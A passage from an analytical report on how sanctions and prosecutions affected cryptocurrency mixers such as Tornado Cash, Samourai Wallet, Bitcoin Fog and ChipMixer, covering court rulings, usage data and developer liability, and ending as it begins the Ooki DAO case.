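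The three thefts add up to about $559 million, or 8% of the $7 billion. Treasury did not explain in the announcement how it had identified the rest as laundered.

Treasury had sanctioned another mixer, Blender.io, three months earlier, but Tornado Cash was the first non-custodial smart contract on the sanctions list. Treasury said Tornado Cash had "repeatedly failed to impose effective controls". That criticism could apply to the people who ran the website and designed new features, but nobody could add controls to the pools. Treasury also said that sanctions were meant to change behaviour rather than to punish. Since nobody could alter the pools, the sanctions could only work through the people and businesses around them.

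The law behind the sanctions lets the president block property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, so Treasury also needed to identify someone with an interest in the contracts. On 8 November 2022 it replaced the August designation with one covering 53 Ethereum addresses. The announcement, U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Designates DPRK Weapons Representatives* (2022), cited support for North Korea as an additional legal ground and described Tornado Cash as an "entity" that provided its service through smart contracts. Guidance quoted in WorldECR's *OFAC clarifies definition of designated 'Tornado Cash person'* defined this entity as the founders, the other developers and the DAO. Treasury did not sanction any of them individually at that stage.

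### How access services responded

The main Tornado Cash websites soon went offline. GitHub removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts. Most wallets reach Ethereum through companies called node providers, and two of the largest, Infura and Alchemy, blocked requests to Tornado Cash. Some wallets disabled the mixer's website or showed a warning, and some exchanges rejected transactions involving the listed addresses.

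Issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze the tokens at an address by adding it to a blocklist in the token's contract. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze about 75,000 USDC at the listed addresses. Its competitor Tether said it would not freeze such addresses unless law enforcement asked it to. Nobody could freeze the Ether in the pools, because Ether has no issuer.

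Some of these businesses did more than the sanctions required. Treasury said in guidance on 13 September that Americans could still copy, publish, discuss and teach the code (Ropes & Gray, *OFAC Issues FAQs to Clarify Tornado Cash Sanctions*). GitHub then restored the code.

The guidance also covered lawful users who had deposited money before the sanctions and could no longer legally withdraw it. They could apply for a licence, and Treasury promised a "favorable licensing policy", according to The Block's *Treasury says sanctions on Tornado Cash don't stop people from sharing code*. It also addressed dusting, in which people were sent small, unrequested amounts from Tornado Cash. The rules technically required recipients to block and report the money, but the law firm Willkie (2022) reported that Treasury would not prioritise action against people who filed these reports late if dusting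 was their only connection to sanctions.

### Block producers who left transactions out

A transaction takes effect only when someone includes it in a block, the batch of entries that Ethereum adds to its ledger every 12 seconds. Since September 2022, this has usually involved three parties. A builder assembles a block, a relay passes it on, and a randomly chosen proposer picks the block that pays best without seeing its contents. By late 2022, builders in this system produced more than 90% of blocks, according to *SoK* (2022), a survey of the technology.

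A builder can leave Tornado Cash transactions out of its blocks, a relay can reject blocks that contain them, and a proposer can accept blocks only from builders or relays that comply with the sanctions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that relays promising to comply let some sanctioned transactions through, but far fewer than other relays did. Some got through because relays were slow to update their blocklists. When Treasury listed new addresses on 8 November 2022, for example, Flashbots' relay did not update its blocklist until 10 November.

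Leaving transactions out mostly slows them down. If a share *f* of blocks comes from producers who exclude Tornado Cash, and the others always include it, the average wait is roughly

12 ÷ (1 − *f*) seconds

At one stage, about 46% of blocks came from producers who intended to comply. At that share, the formula gives a wait of 22 seconds, 85% longer than normal. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) reports the same average delay of 85%. If 80% of producers complied, the wait would be one minute, and at 99% it would be 20 minutes. Practically every producer would have to exclude a transaction to stop it entirely.

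Compliance also weakened. *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*, from The Block, reports that the daily share of blocks passing through compliant relays had dropped to 27%, from 80% in November 2022.

Brownworth and colleagues tracked 12 large builders, which together produced 79% of Ethereum's blocks. On 17 August 2023 a federal judge in Texas upheld the sanctions, and the ruling led several of the 12 that had regularly included Tornado Cash transactions to stop towards the end of that month. From then until December, nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions handled by the 12 went through one company, Titan Builder, which had produced about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks since February.

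The effect on the whole network was small. Across all builders, the share of blocks with a Tornado Cash transaction fell by about 0.2 percentage points after the ruling, a result that was barely significant. Excluding Titan and one other builder, the share fell by about 0.8 points, from a little over 1%. Even if Titan had been the only builder willing to include these transactions, the average wait would have been just under two minutes, according to the formula.

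The researchers call this reliance on one builder fragile, because Titan could have changed its policy at any time. But anyone can become a builder, so another company might have taken Titan's place.

Money does not seem to explain why some producers kept including the transactions. Blocks that contained them earned lower priority fees, which users pay to have their transactions handled sooner. The researchers conclude that the motive was philosophical. However, a producer who had simply neglected to set up filtering would look the same in the data. The researchers also acknowledge that some producers may have believed they were not breaking the law.

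### How far use fell

The New York Fed researchers measured the effect on users by comparing activity in the four Ether pools before and after the announcement, using Ethereum records from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average on Ethereum | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
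| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The market value of TORN fell by about 60% within days. It had been rising until the day before the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect the sanctions.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of the sanctions from that of other events at the time. Dutch police arrested Pertsev in the same week, which probably also frightened users away. The researchers also cannot tell which users were American. Most of the restrictions did not apply to foreigners, so some activity would have continued even if every American had obeyed.

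Cristodaro and colleagues found that Tornado Cash transactions fell by more than 90% within a month of the sanctions on each of the three blockchains they studied, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. Their Ethereum figure is larger than the New York Fed's partly because it covers only the first weeks, before some users returned. The fall on the other two blockchains is more surprising, because they had weaker ties to American companies. The researchers suggest that users were worried about their reputations, and that large wallets applied the same compliance software on every blockchain.

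Losing users also makes a mixer less useful to those who remain, because there are fewer deposits that each withdrawal could have come from, and this can drive more users away. The largest pools emptied first, according to Cristodaro and colleagues.

The two studies disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. The New York Fed found that, after an initial rush to withdraw, the three smaller Ether pools grew beyond their pre-sanctions average, while the 100-Ether pool stayed below its average. Cristodaro and colleagues say the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking.

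The second claim is hard to reconcile with the same paper's transaction counts. By June 2025 the 100-Ether pool had received 40,088 deposits and paid out 38,794 withdrawals, leaving 1,294 deposits, or 129,400 Ether. With the other three pools, the total was about 148,000 Ether. The paper says the pools held more than 200,000 Ether before the sanctions, so if the peak was close to that figure, they had shrunk by about a quarter. The New York Fed's account of a partial recovery therefore seems more accurate. Even so, a large pool offers less privacy than its size suggests if a few people own most of the deposits, and far fewer new people were joining.

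The recovery of the smaller pools suggests that people moving modest sums still found the mixer useful. North Korea also returned to Tornado Cash, laundering $147.5 million through it in March 2024, according to UN sanctions monitors. The country's Lazarus Group had already been under US sanctions since 2019, so the ban on using the mixer gave the group little reason to stop.

### Security and privacy

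Treasury's case for the sanctions rested largely on North Korea. In his opinion for the appeals court, Willett cites figures showing that the share of the country's illicit cryptocurrency passing through mixers rose from 21% in 2019 to 42% in 2020 and over 65% in 2021. North Korea uses the proceeds to pay for nuclear weapons and missiles.

Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead blacklist specific addresses, which would spare lawful users. Exchanges can refuse money that comes straight from a thief's address, but once the money has passed through a mixer, they cannot tell which withdrawal is the thief's. That is a strong argument for acting against the mixer itself, even though many of its users have done nothing wrong.

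Six users challenged the sanctions in court with financial backing from Coinbase, a large exchange, as Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash, crypto 'mixer' accused of laundering North Korea money* notes. They had ordinary reasons for wanting privacy. Tyler Almeida had donated to Ukraine's war effort and feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift. Kevin Vitale began using the mixer after learning that someone had linked his cryptocurrency activity to his home address. Joseph Van Loon wanted to run a blockchain service without becoming a target for attacks. Bank customers get this privacy by default, but on a public blockchain, anyone who learns who owns an address can read its whole transaction history.

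Willett also cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had links to laundering. Both sides can use this figure, because it is a high proportion for any financial service but also means investigators had not tied most of the money to crime.

The two interests are hard to separate because lawful users' deposits help hide the criminals' deposits. When sanctions drive lawful users away, North Korea's withdrawals become easier to trace, but people like Almeida lose privacy for the same reason. Whether that loss was justified depends partly on how much the sanctions hindered North Korea, and the laundering in 2024 suggests that the mixer still hid funds well enough for North Korean hackers to find it worth using.

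The users who challenged the sanctions also argued that they violated their right to free speech, partly by discouraging developers from publishing code. According to Steptoe's *Critical Tornado Cash Developments Have Significant Implications for DeFi AML and Sanctions Compliance*, the trial judge rejected this argument because the designation blocked transactions but left people free to work with the code in other ways. GitHub's removal of the code somewhat supports the users' argument, though the company restored it after Treasury clarified the rules. The users did not appeal this part of the ruling, so the appeals court did not consider it.

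### Why the appeals court ruled against Treasury

The sanctions were lawful only if Treasury could establish that Tornado Cash was a foreign person or entity, that its contracts were property, and that it had an interest in them. In August 2023 the trial judge, Robert Pitman, accepted all three points. He compared the contracts to a vending machine, a standing offer to anyone who puts in money. He found that the DAO had an interest in the contracts because relayed withdrawals generated fees.

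The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed his decision on 26 November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The court needed to decide only whether the immutable contracts were property. Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so the appeals court interpreted "property" for itself.

Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owning something normally includes the right to keep others from using it. Nobody can keep anyone from using the pools. He noted that even under the sanctions, North Korean hackers could withdraw their money.

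Treasury's own regulations define property to include "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature", but the court found that the pools were neither:

- **Contracts.** A contract needs at least two parties, and an immutable program has nobody on the other side to make or accept an offer. A vending machine has an owner who can restock it or unplug it, but the developers of Tornado Cash could not unplug the pools.
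- **Services.** In the court's view, a service involves human effort. The pools are a tool that people can use to provide a service, and they do nothing until a user sends a deposit or asks for a withdrawal.

Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the contracts much as an owner profits from a patent. Willett replied that the fees came from the changeable relayer registry, not the pools. The comparison also fails because, unlike the pools, a patent has an owner.

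The feature that makes the pools ownerless also put them outside this law. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" but said only Congress could fix a statute written in 1977.

The decision is narrow. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains that the users had sued only over the immutable contracts, although Treasury had also listed changeable ones. Willett observed that developers could disconnect a changeable contract, which suggests that such a contract might count as property. The court expressly left open whether Tornado Cash was an entity and whether it had an interest in the contracts. Treasury may therefore still be able to sanction a relayer registry, a voting contract or the people who run a mixer.

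### The delisting and the final judgment

The appeals court sent the case back to Pitman to enter a judgment for the users. Treasury asked him to limit the judgment to the immutable contracts, and argued that cancelling the whole designation would harm national security, according to the DeFi Education Fund, which advocates for decentralised finance. But on 21 March 2025, Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list.

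Treasury said it had used its discretion after reviewing "novel legal and policy issues", and did not say that the ruling had required the removal. The same day, government lawyers told Pitman in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2025) that the case was moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. If he had agreed, the users would have had no final judgment to stop Treasury from imposing the same sanctions again.

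Pitman disagreed. In an order quoted in Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory*, he pointed out that Treasury had not promised to leave Tornado Cash alone and might reenact "precisely the same" designation. On 28 April he ruled the designation unlawful and permanently barred Treasury from enforcing it.

Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy think tank, had brought a separate challenge in Florida. The trial court there upheld the sanctions in 2023, and Coin Center appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. After the delisting, both sides asked to end the case. On 3 July 2025 the appeals court vacated the Florida ruling and ordered the lower court to dismiss the suit, as CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal* reports. Neither trial court ruling in Treasury's favour now stands, but the Fifth Circuit's decision binds only the federal courts in Texas,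 Louisiana and Mississippi.

One of Tornado Cash's founders and the mixers Blender.io and Sinbad.io remained on the sanctions list, according to *A Whirlwind of Change* (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025). The criminal cases against the developers continued too, because they concerned what the developers had done rather than who owned the contracts.

The users won in court, but the sanctions had been in force for more than two and a half years by the time Treasury lifted them. Most of the drop in Tornado Cash's use came in the first few weeks, long before any court ruled on whether the sanctions were legal.

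### Use after the sanctions ended

Cristodaro and colleagues followed Tornado Cash activity until 19 June 2025, three months after the sanctions were lifted, and found no substantial rebound on any of the three blockchains. Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain each had a few hundred transactions a week. People may have stayed away because the pools now offered less privacy, and perhaps also because the criminal cases were unresolved.

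The pools still held a substantial amount of money in December 2026. On 6 December, the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the blockchain's development, warned about BN256, a form of cryptography that Tornado Cash uses to check its proofs. By the next day, users had withdrawn more than $28 million, according to figures from the analytics company Chainalysis cited in *Tornado Cash users withdraw $28M of ETH since BN256 cryptography warning* (Harrison, 2026). This was about 19,000 Ether at that day's price.

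Harrison links the warning to rapid advances in cryptography made with AI. Nobody can replace the cryptography in the pools, so worried users can only withdraw their deposits. If enough do, a flaw in the cryptography could empty the pools more thoroughly than the sanctions did.

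## Prosecuting the people behind mixers

Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash failed in court because nobody owned its pools. Prosecutors could still convict its developers because they had to prove only what the developers had done. Courts in the Netherlands and the United States each convicted one developer, but the pools kept running. Arrests and seizures have worked better against mixers that needed someone to run a server.

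### Operators who held the money

The operator of a custodial mixer runs its servers and holds the keys to users' coins, so police have a person to arrest, machines to seize and money to confiscate.

Bitcoin Fog, which opened in October 2011, was the longest-running mixer of this kind on the darknet, the part of the internet people reach through software that hides their location. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison* reports that the service moved more than 1.2 million bitcoin, worth nearly $400 million at the time. It stopped only when American agents arrested Roman Sterlingov, a citizen of Russia and Sweden, at Los Angeles airport in April 2021.

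In March 2024 a jury in Washington, D.C., convicted Sterlingov of conspiring to launder money and of running an unlicensed money transmitting business, among other charges. That November the judge sentenced him to 150 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $395.6 million, along with his interest in about 1,350 bitcoin from the mixer's wallet, then worth more than $103 million.

The $395.6 million is roughly the total that passed through Bitcoin Fog in ten years, but investigators traced much less of it directly to crime. About 487,000 bitcoin, worth $55 million at the time, came straight from darknet markets, which is around 40% of the coins and 14% of their value. The real criminal share was probably higher, since criminals often move coins through other wallets first.

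Sterlingov said he had only been a customer of Bitcoin Fog, so the case depended largely on whether investigators had identified the right man. They had traced payments from the mixer to exchange accounts in his name. On 25 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld his conviction. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court found the forensic evidence reliable enough and the case sufficiently connected to Washington.

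The second finding helps prosecutors pursue services based abroad. Sterlingov's lawyers had objected that an undercover agent created the connection to Washington, according to L33tz and Baydakova's report on the May appeal hearing for the news site The Rage. After the 2024 verdict, the U.S. Department of Justice said that any cryptocurrency service that reaches the United States must follow American law.

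Police closed ChipMixer, another custodial mixer, without arresting anyone. It ran mainly on Tor, a network that conceals where a server is, but German police found its servers and seized them on 15 March 2023. Riehle's *ChipMixer Taken Down* lists four servers, seven terabytes of data and about 1,909 bitcoin as seized. American authorities seized two domain names and charged Minh Quốc Nguyễn, who was last known to be living in Hanoi (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

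The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Investigation Leads to Takedown of Darknet Cryptocurrency Mixer* accuses ChipMixer of laundering more than $3 billion. The amounts it itemises total about $950 million, just under a third of the alleged sum. The largest is over $700 million in stolen funds, some of it taken by North Korean hackers.

### What counts as transmitting money

American prosecutors have relied heavily on section 1960 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to run an "unlicensed money transmitting business". A business can fall under this law in three ways:

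1. It lacks a licence that its state requires.
2. It has not registered with FinCEN, the Treasury bureau responsible for fighting money laundering.
3. It moves funds that the defendant knows to be the proceeds of crime, or to be intended to promote one.

The word "unlicensed" is misleading in the third case, because a fully licensed business can still break the law by knowingly moving criminal money. The maximum sentence is five years.

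Courts readily applied this law to custodial mixers. Money Laundering News (2021), a legal blog, compares the Bitcoin Fog charges with an earlier case against Larry Harmon over Helix, a mixer that sent out more than $300 million in bitcoin. The court in the Harmon case held that a service can be transmitting money even if it takes in and pays out only bitcoin.

Non-custodial mixers are harder to classify. Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, a service that accepts and passes on customers' money to make it anonymous is a money transmitter, but a supplier of anonymising software is not. The developers of Samourai Wallet and Tornado Cash wrote software that left users in control of their funds, but they also ran services that most users relied on.

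### Samourai Wallet: users held the coins, the founders ran the server

Samourai Wallet was a bitcoin app for phones. Its mixing feature, Whirlpool, arranged CoinJoins, which are single transactions that combine coins from several people. If ten people each put in 0.1 bitcoin, the transaction pays 0.1 bitcoin to each of ten new addresses, and an observer cannot tell which address belongs to whom. Everyone has to sign the transaction, so the organiser cannot take the coins. But a server called a coordinator has to bring the users together and assemble the transaction. Samourai's founders, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, ran that server.

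More than 80,000 bitcoin, worth over $2 billion, passed through Samourai Wallet's Whirlpool and a related feature, according to the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025). The founders collected over $6 million in fees. Prosecutors traced about $237 million of the total, roughly 12%, to crime.

In April 2024 the authorities arrested both founders, Rodriguez and Hill, and seized Samourai's domain name, and the IRS declared the service "closed for business". Both men pleaded guilty in the summer of 2025 to conspiring to run a business that knowingly moved criminal proceeds, so no jury heard the case. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Mixer Co-Founder Gets Four Years in Money-Laundering Case* (2025) describes Hill's plea as part of a deal with prosecutors.

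The pleas left open whether coordinating a CoinJoin counts as transmitting money. According to a defence filing, FinCEN officials had told prosecutors before the indictment that Samourai's lack of custody strongly suggested it was not a money services business, the kind of company that must register. Prosecutors could reply that the third part of section 1960 applies even without a duty to register, but a court would still have had to decide whether Samourai transmitted money.

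The evidence of the founders' intent was strong. On a darknet forum, Hill recommended Whirlpool to someone who had asked how to "clean dirty BTC". Rodriguez publicly encouraged people who had hacked a social media platform to send the proceeds to Whirlpool. In a private message, he described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin".

In November 2025 Judge Denise Cote sentenced Rodriguez to five years, the maximum, and Hill to four. Each also had to pay a $250,000 fine, and together they forfeited the $6.4 million Samourai had earned in fees. Invezz (2025) reports that Rodriguez started a public petition for a presidential pardon. In December President Trump said he would look at the case.

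### The trial of Roman Storm

Tornado Cash's pools need no coordinator, so prosecutors had to build their case on the founders' other conduct. In August 2023 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov with conspiring to launder money, to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business and to violate the sanctions on North Korea. Before Storm's trial in 2025 they dropped the allegation that he had failed to register with FinCEN but kept the one that he had knowingly moved criminal proceeds.

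According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the two sides agreed that Storm had not laundered any money himself, that he had learned criminals were using Tornado Cash, and that at least some other people used it lawfully. They disputed whether he had willingly taken part in the criminals' activity.

Prosecutors presented Tornado Cash as a business that its founders could have run differently. They argued that Storm chose not to add strong safeguards because he put profit first. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* says that the founders created the service's core features, paid for critical infrastructure, promoted it and cashed out more than $12 million. Storm also kept the service going after the FBI publicly blamed North Korea's Lazarus Group for the March 2022 theft that Treasury later cited in its sanctions.

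The defence answered that users alone held the funds, because only someone with the secret note could withdraw a deposit. It compared Tornado Cash to an encrypted messaging app or a hammer, which people can use for good or bad purposes. It said most of the money had no link to crime, and that the developers had worked on blocking users in some countries and discussed ways to block others.

The blocking efforts were evidence of good faith, but they also showed that the developers had some control over who could use the website. Anyone with enough technical skill could still bypass the website and use the pools directly, so stronger checks would probably have stopped ordinary users more often than North Korean hackers.

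Before the trial, Judge Katherine Polk Failla ruled that a person can transmit money without controlling it. The ruling was a major setback for Storm, whose defence centred on his lack of control over users' funds.

After deliberating for nearly a week, the jury convicted Storm of the money transmitting charge on 6 August 2025 but could not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges. Mayer Brown infers that the jurors were not persuaded that Storm lacked control. But jurors do not give reasons, and after Failla's ruling they could have accepted that he had no control over the funds and still convicted him.

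### The acquittal motion and the retrial

In September 2025 Storm asked Failla to acquit him on every charge, arguing that no reasonable jury could convict on the evidence. She heard arguments in April 2026 and ended the hearing without a decision. "This is a lot," she said, according to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*.

Storm's lawyers argued that maintaining and updating a lawful service does not make someone an accomplice of the criminals who use it. Prosecutors said Storm had helped money launderers and profited from them. One prosecutor caused controversy by implying that people whose funds had mixed with criminal funds in Tornado Cash might also be liable. Taken literally, this could include someone who had used the mixer to donate privately to Ukraine.

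The lawyers also disagreed about whether the trial belonged in New York. Prosecutors argued that investors and a hacker had been there, and that Tornado Cash paid a cloud service that used a Manhattan bank. The defence said that the hacker had not used Tornado Cash for anything illegal and that paying a cloud provider did not further a crime. The D.C. Circuit later rejected a similar objection from Sterlingov. That ruling does not bind a New York court, but prosecutors can cite it.

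Storm's defence also relies on a recent Supreme Court ruling that Cox, an internet provider, was not responsible for music piracy by its customers (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026). The comparison helps Storm insofar as both services have many lawful uses. But Cox was a civil copyright case, and Congress wrote section 1960 to punish people who knowingly move criminal money. The ruling would also have helped Samourai's founders much less, because they had invited criminals to use their service.

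Storm has also complained of a double standard. Chainalysis, which helped the government trace funds for the case, had earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022. Those fees make it harder to argue that everyone who profited from Tornado Cash was a criminal, but they do not rebut the evidence about what Storm knew of particular thefts.

Prosecutors wanted to retry the two unresolved charges in October 2026. In August, with the acquittal motion still undecided, Failla set the retrial for 26 April 2027. Together, the two charges carry up to 40 years in prison, compared with up to five for the charge the jury convicted him on.

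### Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov

Dutch judges went further than the New York jury and in May 2024 convicted Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash developer, of money laundering. They sentenced him to 64 months in prison. Prosecutors had accused him of laundering $1.2 billion. The court found that he "consciously accepted the significant chance" that people were depositing the proceeds of crime (Blockworks, *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*).

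Under this Dutch standard, a developer who knows there is a serious risk of criminal use and carries on anyway can be guilty of laundering. American prosecutors have to prove more to convict Storm of conspiring to launder money, because a jury must find that he agreed with others to do it. This difference may help explain why Pertsev's judges convicted him of laundering while Storm's jury could not agree on the laundering charge.

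Pertsev appealed within two days, as The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (2024) reported. A court later let him leave prison while he prepared his appeal, according to Cointelegraph's *Tornado Cash dev gets Dutch court nod to leave prison amid appeal*.

At a preliminary hearing, Pertsev's lawyers asked for information about the Chainalysis software behind some of the evidence, according to L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal*. DL News reports that his lawyer, Judith de Boer, also argues that the first court was wrong to hold him responsible for letting criminals use the mixer. The DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* describes a 2026 industry event where the appeal was still being discussed as a live case.

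Semenov has not stood trial. The United States sanctioned him the day it announced the charges, and Mayer Brown reported two years later that he was wanted.

### When the author answers for a program's use

In these cases prosecutors have relied on showing that the defendant kept a service running, knew that it was moving criminal money, and profited from it. Developers reply that knowledge is a poor test, since anyone who makes a widely used privacy tool knows that some criminals will use it. They would ask instead whether the developer controlled the users' money.

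Anna, a hypothetical developer, publishes the code for a mixer, makes its contracts immutable and never works on it again. A year later she reads that thieves are using it. Ben, another hypothetical developer, runs a website for the same mixer and takes a fee on each withdrawal. An investigator tracing stolen funds sends him proof that a thief is using his site, and he does nothing.

Anna is probably safe under either test, at least in the United States, because she runs no business and can no longer stop anyone. Ben's case is harder, since he could be guilty under the prosecutors' test, but under the developers' test he is not transmitting money, because he never holds any.

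The developers' test is clearer in advance, because a programmer can find out whether a design gives them control of users' money but cannot easily predict how much criminal use a jury will consider too much. Patrick Wilson of the Solana Policy Institute, which lobbies for the blockchain industry, made this objection after Storm's April hearing, saying the government's theory could make lawful work on a non-custodial tool illegitimate once criminals used it at some unspecified scale.

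But a test based only on custody would ignore other kinds of control that people like Ben have. He can refuse to serve the thief even though he cannot return the stolen money.

Developers may also have more control than they admit. *North Korea's Favorite Bitcoin Mixer Criticized for Not Blocking Stolen Funds* (Torpey, 2026) gives the example of THORChain, a service for exchanging one cryptocurrency for another. THORChain described itself as too decentralised to block individual exchanges of stolen funds. Yet when a thief took about $10 million from THORChain itself earlier that year, the people who run its computers used a cruder form of control and halted all trading.

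Under the prosecutors' test, Ben takes on more legal risk than Anna because he stayed involved, even though only he could block a thief or warn users about a flaw. If the law treats walking away as the safest choice, more software may become ownerless. Courts could reduce this problem by giving developers credit for reasonable safeguards, even if a determined criminal could get around them.

### The government's changing position

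The Justice Department narrowed its charging policy in 2025, after charging Storm but before convicting him. In an April memo titled "Ending Regulation by Prosecution", the Deputy Attorney General wrote that the department "is not a digital assets regulator". He told prosecutors to stop charging regulatory violations such as unlicensed money transmitting in cases involving digital assets, unless the defendant knew of the requirement and wilfully broke it. Storm's prosecutors dropped the registration allegation the following month.

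Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's Criminal Division, said in a speech in Wyoming that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He added that the department would not approve new charges under the third part of section 1960 over software that is truly decentralised, only automates transactions between users and gives no third party custody and control of their assets.

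That comes close to the developers' test, but it offers them limited protection. It covers only new charges under section 1960, so it does not prevent the retrial of Storm for laundering and sanctions violations. A policy speech also does not bind later administrations. Prosecutors can bring conspiracy charges years after the conduct, so a developer who relied on the speech could be charged by a later department that takes a different view.

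FinCEN also withdrew a proposal that would have put pressure on access services instead of developers. In October 2023 it had proposed labeling mixing a "primary money laundering concern". Banks, exchanges and other regulated institutions would have had to report transactions they suspected of involving a mixer, particularly one with foreign connections, according to Blockworks' *FinCEN seeks tighter controls on crypto mixing services*.

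Only Congress can make the protection for developers permanent. The main bill that would do so is the Clarity Act, a broad bill regulating digital assets that the House of Representatives passed in July 2025. Under the House version, developers who do not control users' funds would not be money transmitters. The idea comes from an older bill, the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden reintroduced in January 2026.

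That month, the top Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee objected to similar wording in a Senate draft, partly because they thought it would weaken the law used against Storm. The Clarity Act was still before the Senate in the summer. Gibson Dunn's *Digital Assets Recent Updates* (2026) reports that Lummis released a merged text on 22 July, with little time left before the summer recess.

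A bill of this kind could settle how money transmission law applies to Ben, but he could still face a laundering charge. Section 1960 appeals to prosecutors because they do not have to prove that the defendant agreed to hide anything. Without Section 1960, they would need evidence more like the messages from Samourai's founders.

### What the prosecutions changed

How much a prosecution stopped depended mostly on what the accused had been running.

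| Mixer | Who held users' money | What the accused ran, or allegedly ran | What happened to the mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Fog | The operator | The whole service | Stopped at the arrest in April 2021 |
| ChipMixer | The operator | The whole service | Stopped when police seized the servers in March 2023 |
| Samourai Wallet | Users | The app and the coordinator | Stopped at the arrests in April 2024, but others later revived Whirlpool |
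| Tornado Cash | Users, through smart contracts | The website and parts of the surrounding service | The pools are still running |

The effect of the Tornado Cash prosecutions is hard to separate from that of the sanctions, which Treasury announced the same week Pertsev was arrested.

The clearest signs of deterrence came from companies that prosecutors had not charged. Within days of the Samourai arrests, the French company behind Phoenix, a non-custodial bitcoin wallet, said it would withdraw the app from American app stores. A week later zkSNACKs, which ran the main coordinator for a CoinJoin app called Wasabi Wallet, said it would shut the coordinator down. Phoenix returned to the American stores in 2025, in the same month that the Justice Department published its memo.

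Defending a case like Storm's is also expensive enough to worry a small developer. By the verdict, supporters had raised $4.7 million for his defence, and the Ethereum Foundation had pledged $500,000 towards an appeal.

People kept using CoinJoin after zkSNACKs closed its coordinator. Wasabi's software can work with any coordinator, and other people soon set up their own. In a 2025 public alert quoted by Torpey, the U.S. Secret Service called Kruw.io "the most prolific" of these new coordinators. The alert said that the Lazarus Group had mixed about $14.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency through it.

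By November 2026 the sums were much larger. In September, thieves whom Torpey links to North Korea had taken $387.5 million from the exchange Bitget. The analytics firm Arkham traced 2,267 bitcoin, worth about $161 million, leaving the thieves' wallets over 11 days. About 91% went directly into CoinJoins that used Wasabi's protocol, and Kruw's coordinator handled 99.9% of the tracked volume on that protocol. If nearly all of those coins went through Kruw's coordinator, the thieves supplied about 60% of the new bitcoin entering it in that period.

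Before it closed, zkSNACKs screened out some coins linked to crime. Critics say that Kruw, the pseudonymous operator of the new coordinator, could do the same but chooses not to. Tom Robinson of the analytics firm Elliptic said the service had accepted 4.8 bitcoin from addresses on a public list of funds stolen from another exchange, Binance. The fear of prosecution may therefore have driven out a relatively cautious operator and left the business to one who was less worried.

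In a dispute over an earlier theft, Kruw argued that people cannot prove they have been robbed. The bitcoin developer Peter Todd argues more broadly that any group of users large enough to provide anonymity will include criminals. That may be true of a mixer with thousands of unrelated users, but it is a weaker defence of one that gets more than half its new money from a single theft.

The Secret Service warned in its alert that it is a crime to operate a mixer while knowing that it processes illicit funds. Kruw's coordinator is a server that somebody runs, so police could stop it as they stopped Samourai's. Its users would keep their coins and software and would need only another coordinator.

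## Ooki DAO: suing an organisation with no legal form

Ooki DAO ran a cryptocurrency trading program on Ethereum. It had no company, address or officers, only token holders who voted on how to run the program. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar trading in the United States, sued the DAO itself. Nobody came to court to defend it. In June 2023 a federal judge ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and told American web hosts and domain registrars to remove its trading pages. The case showed that a court could treat a DAO as a defendant, but it did not settle whether the people who vote in one must pay its debts.

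### How the founders gave up the keys

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, who lived in the US state of Georgia, founded a company called bZeroX. From about June 2019 it ran the bZx Protocol, a set of smart contracts for leveraged trading, in which traders borrow money to make a larger bet. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings* describes a typical trade:

1. A trader who expects Ether to rise against DAI, a stablecoin worth about a dollar, deposits collateral in a contract.
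2. The contract borrows DAI from a pool that other users have funded in return for interest and voting tokens.
3. The contract exchanges the DAI for Ether on a separate exchange.
4. It locks up the Ether and sends the trader a token that represents the bet.

With a fivefold bet on one Ether, the trader gains $500 before fees if the price rises by $100, and the contract takes $500 from the collateral if it falls by $100.

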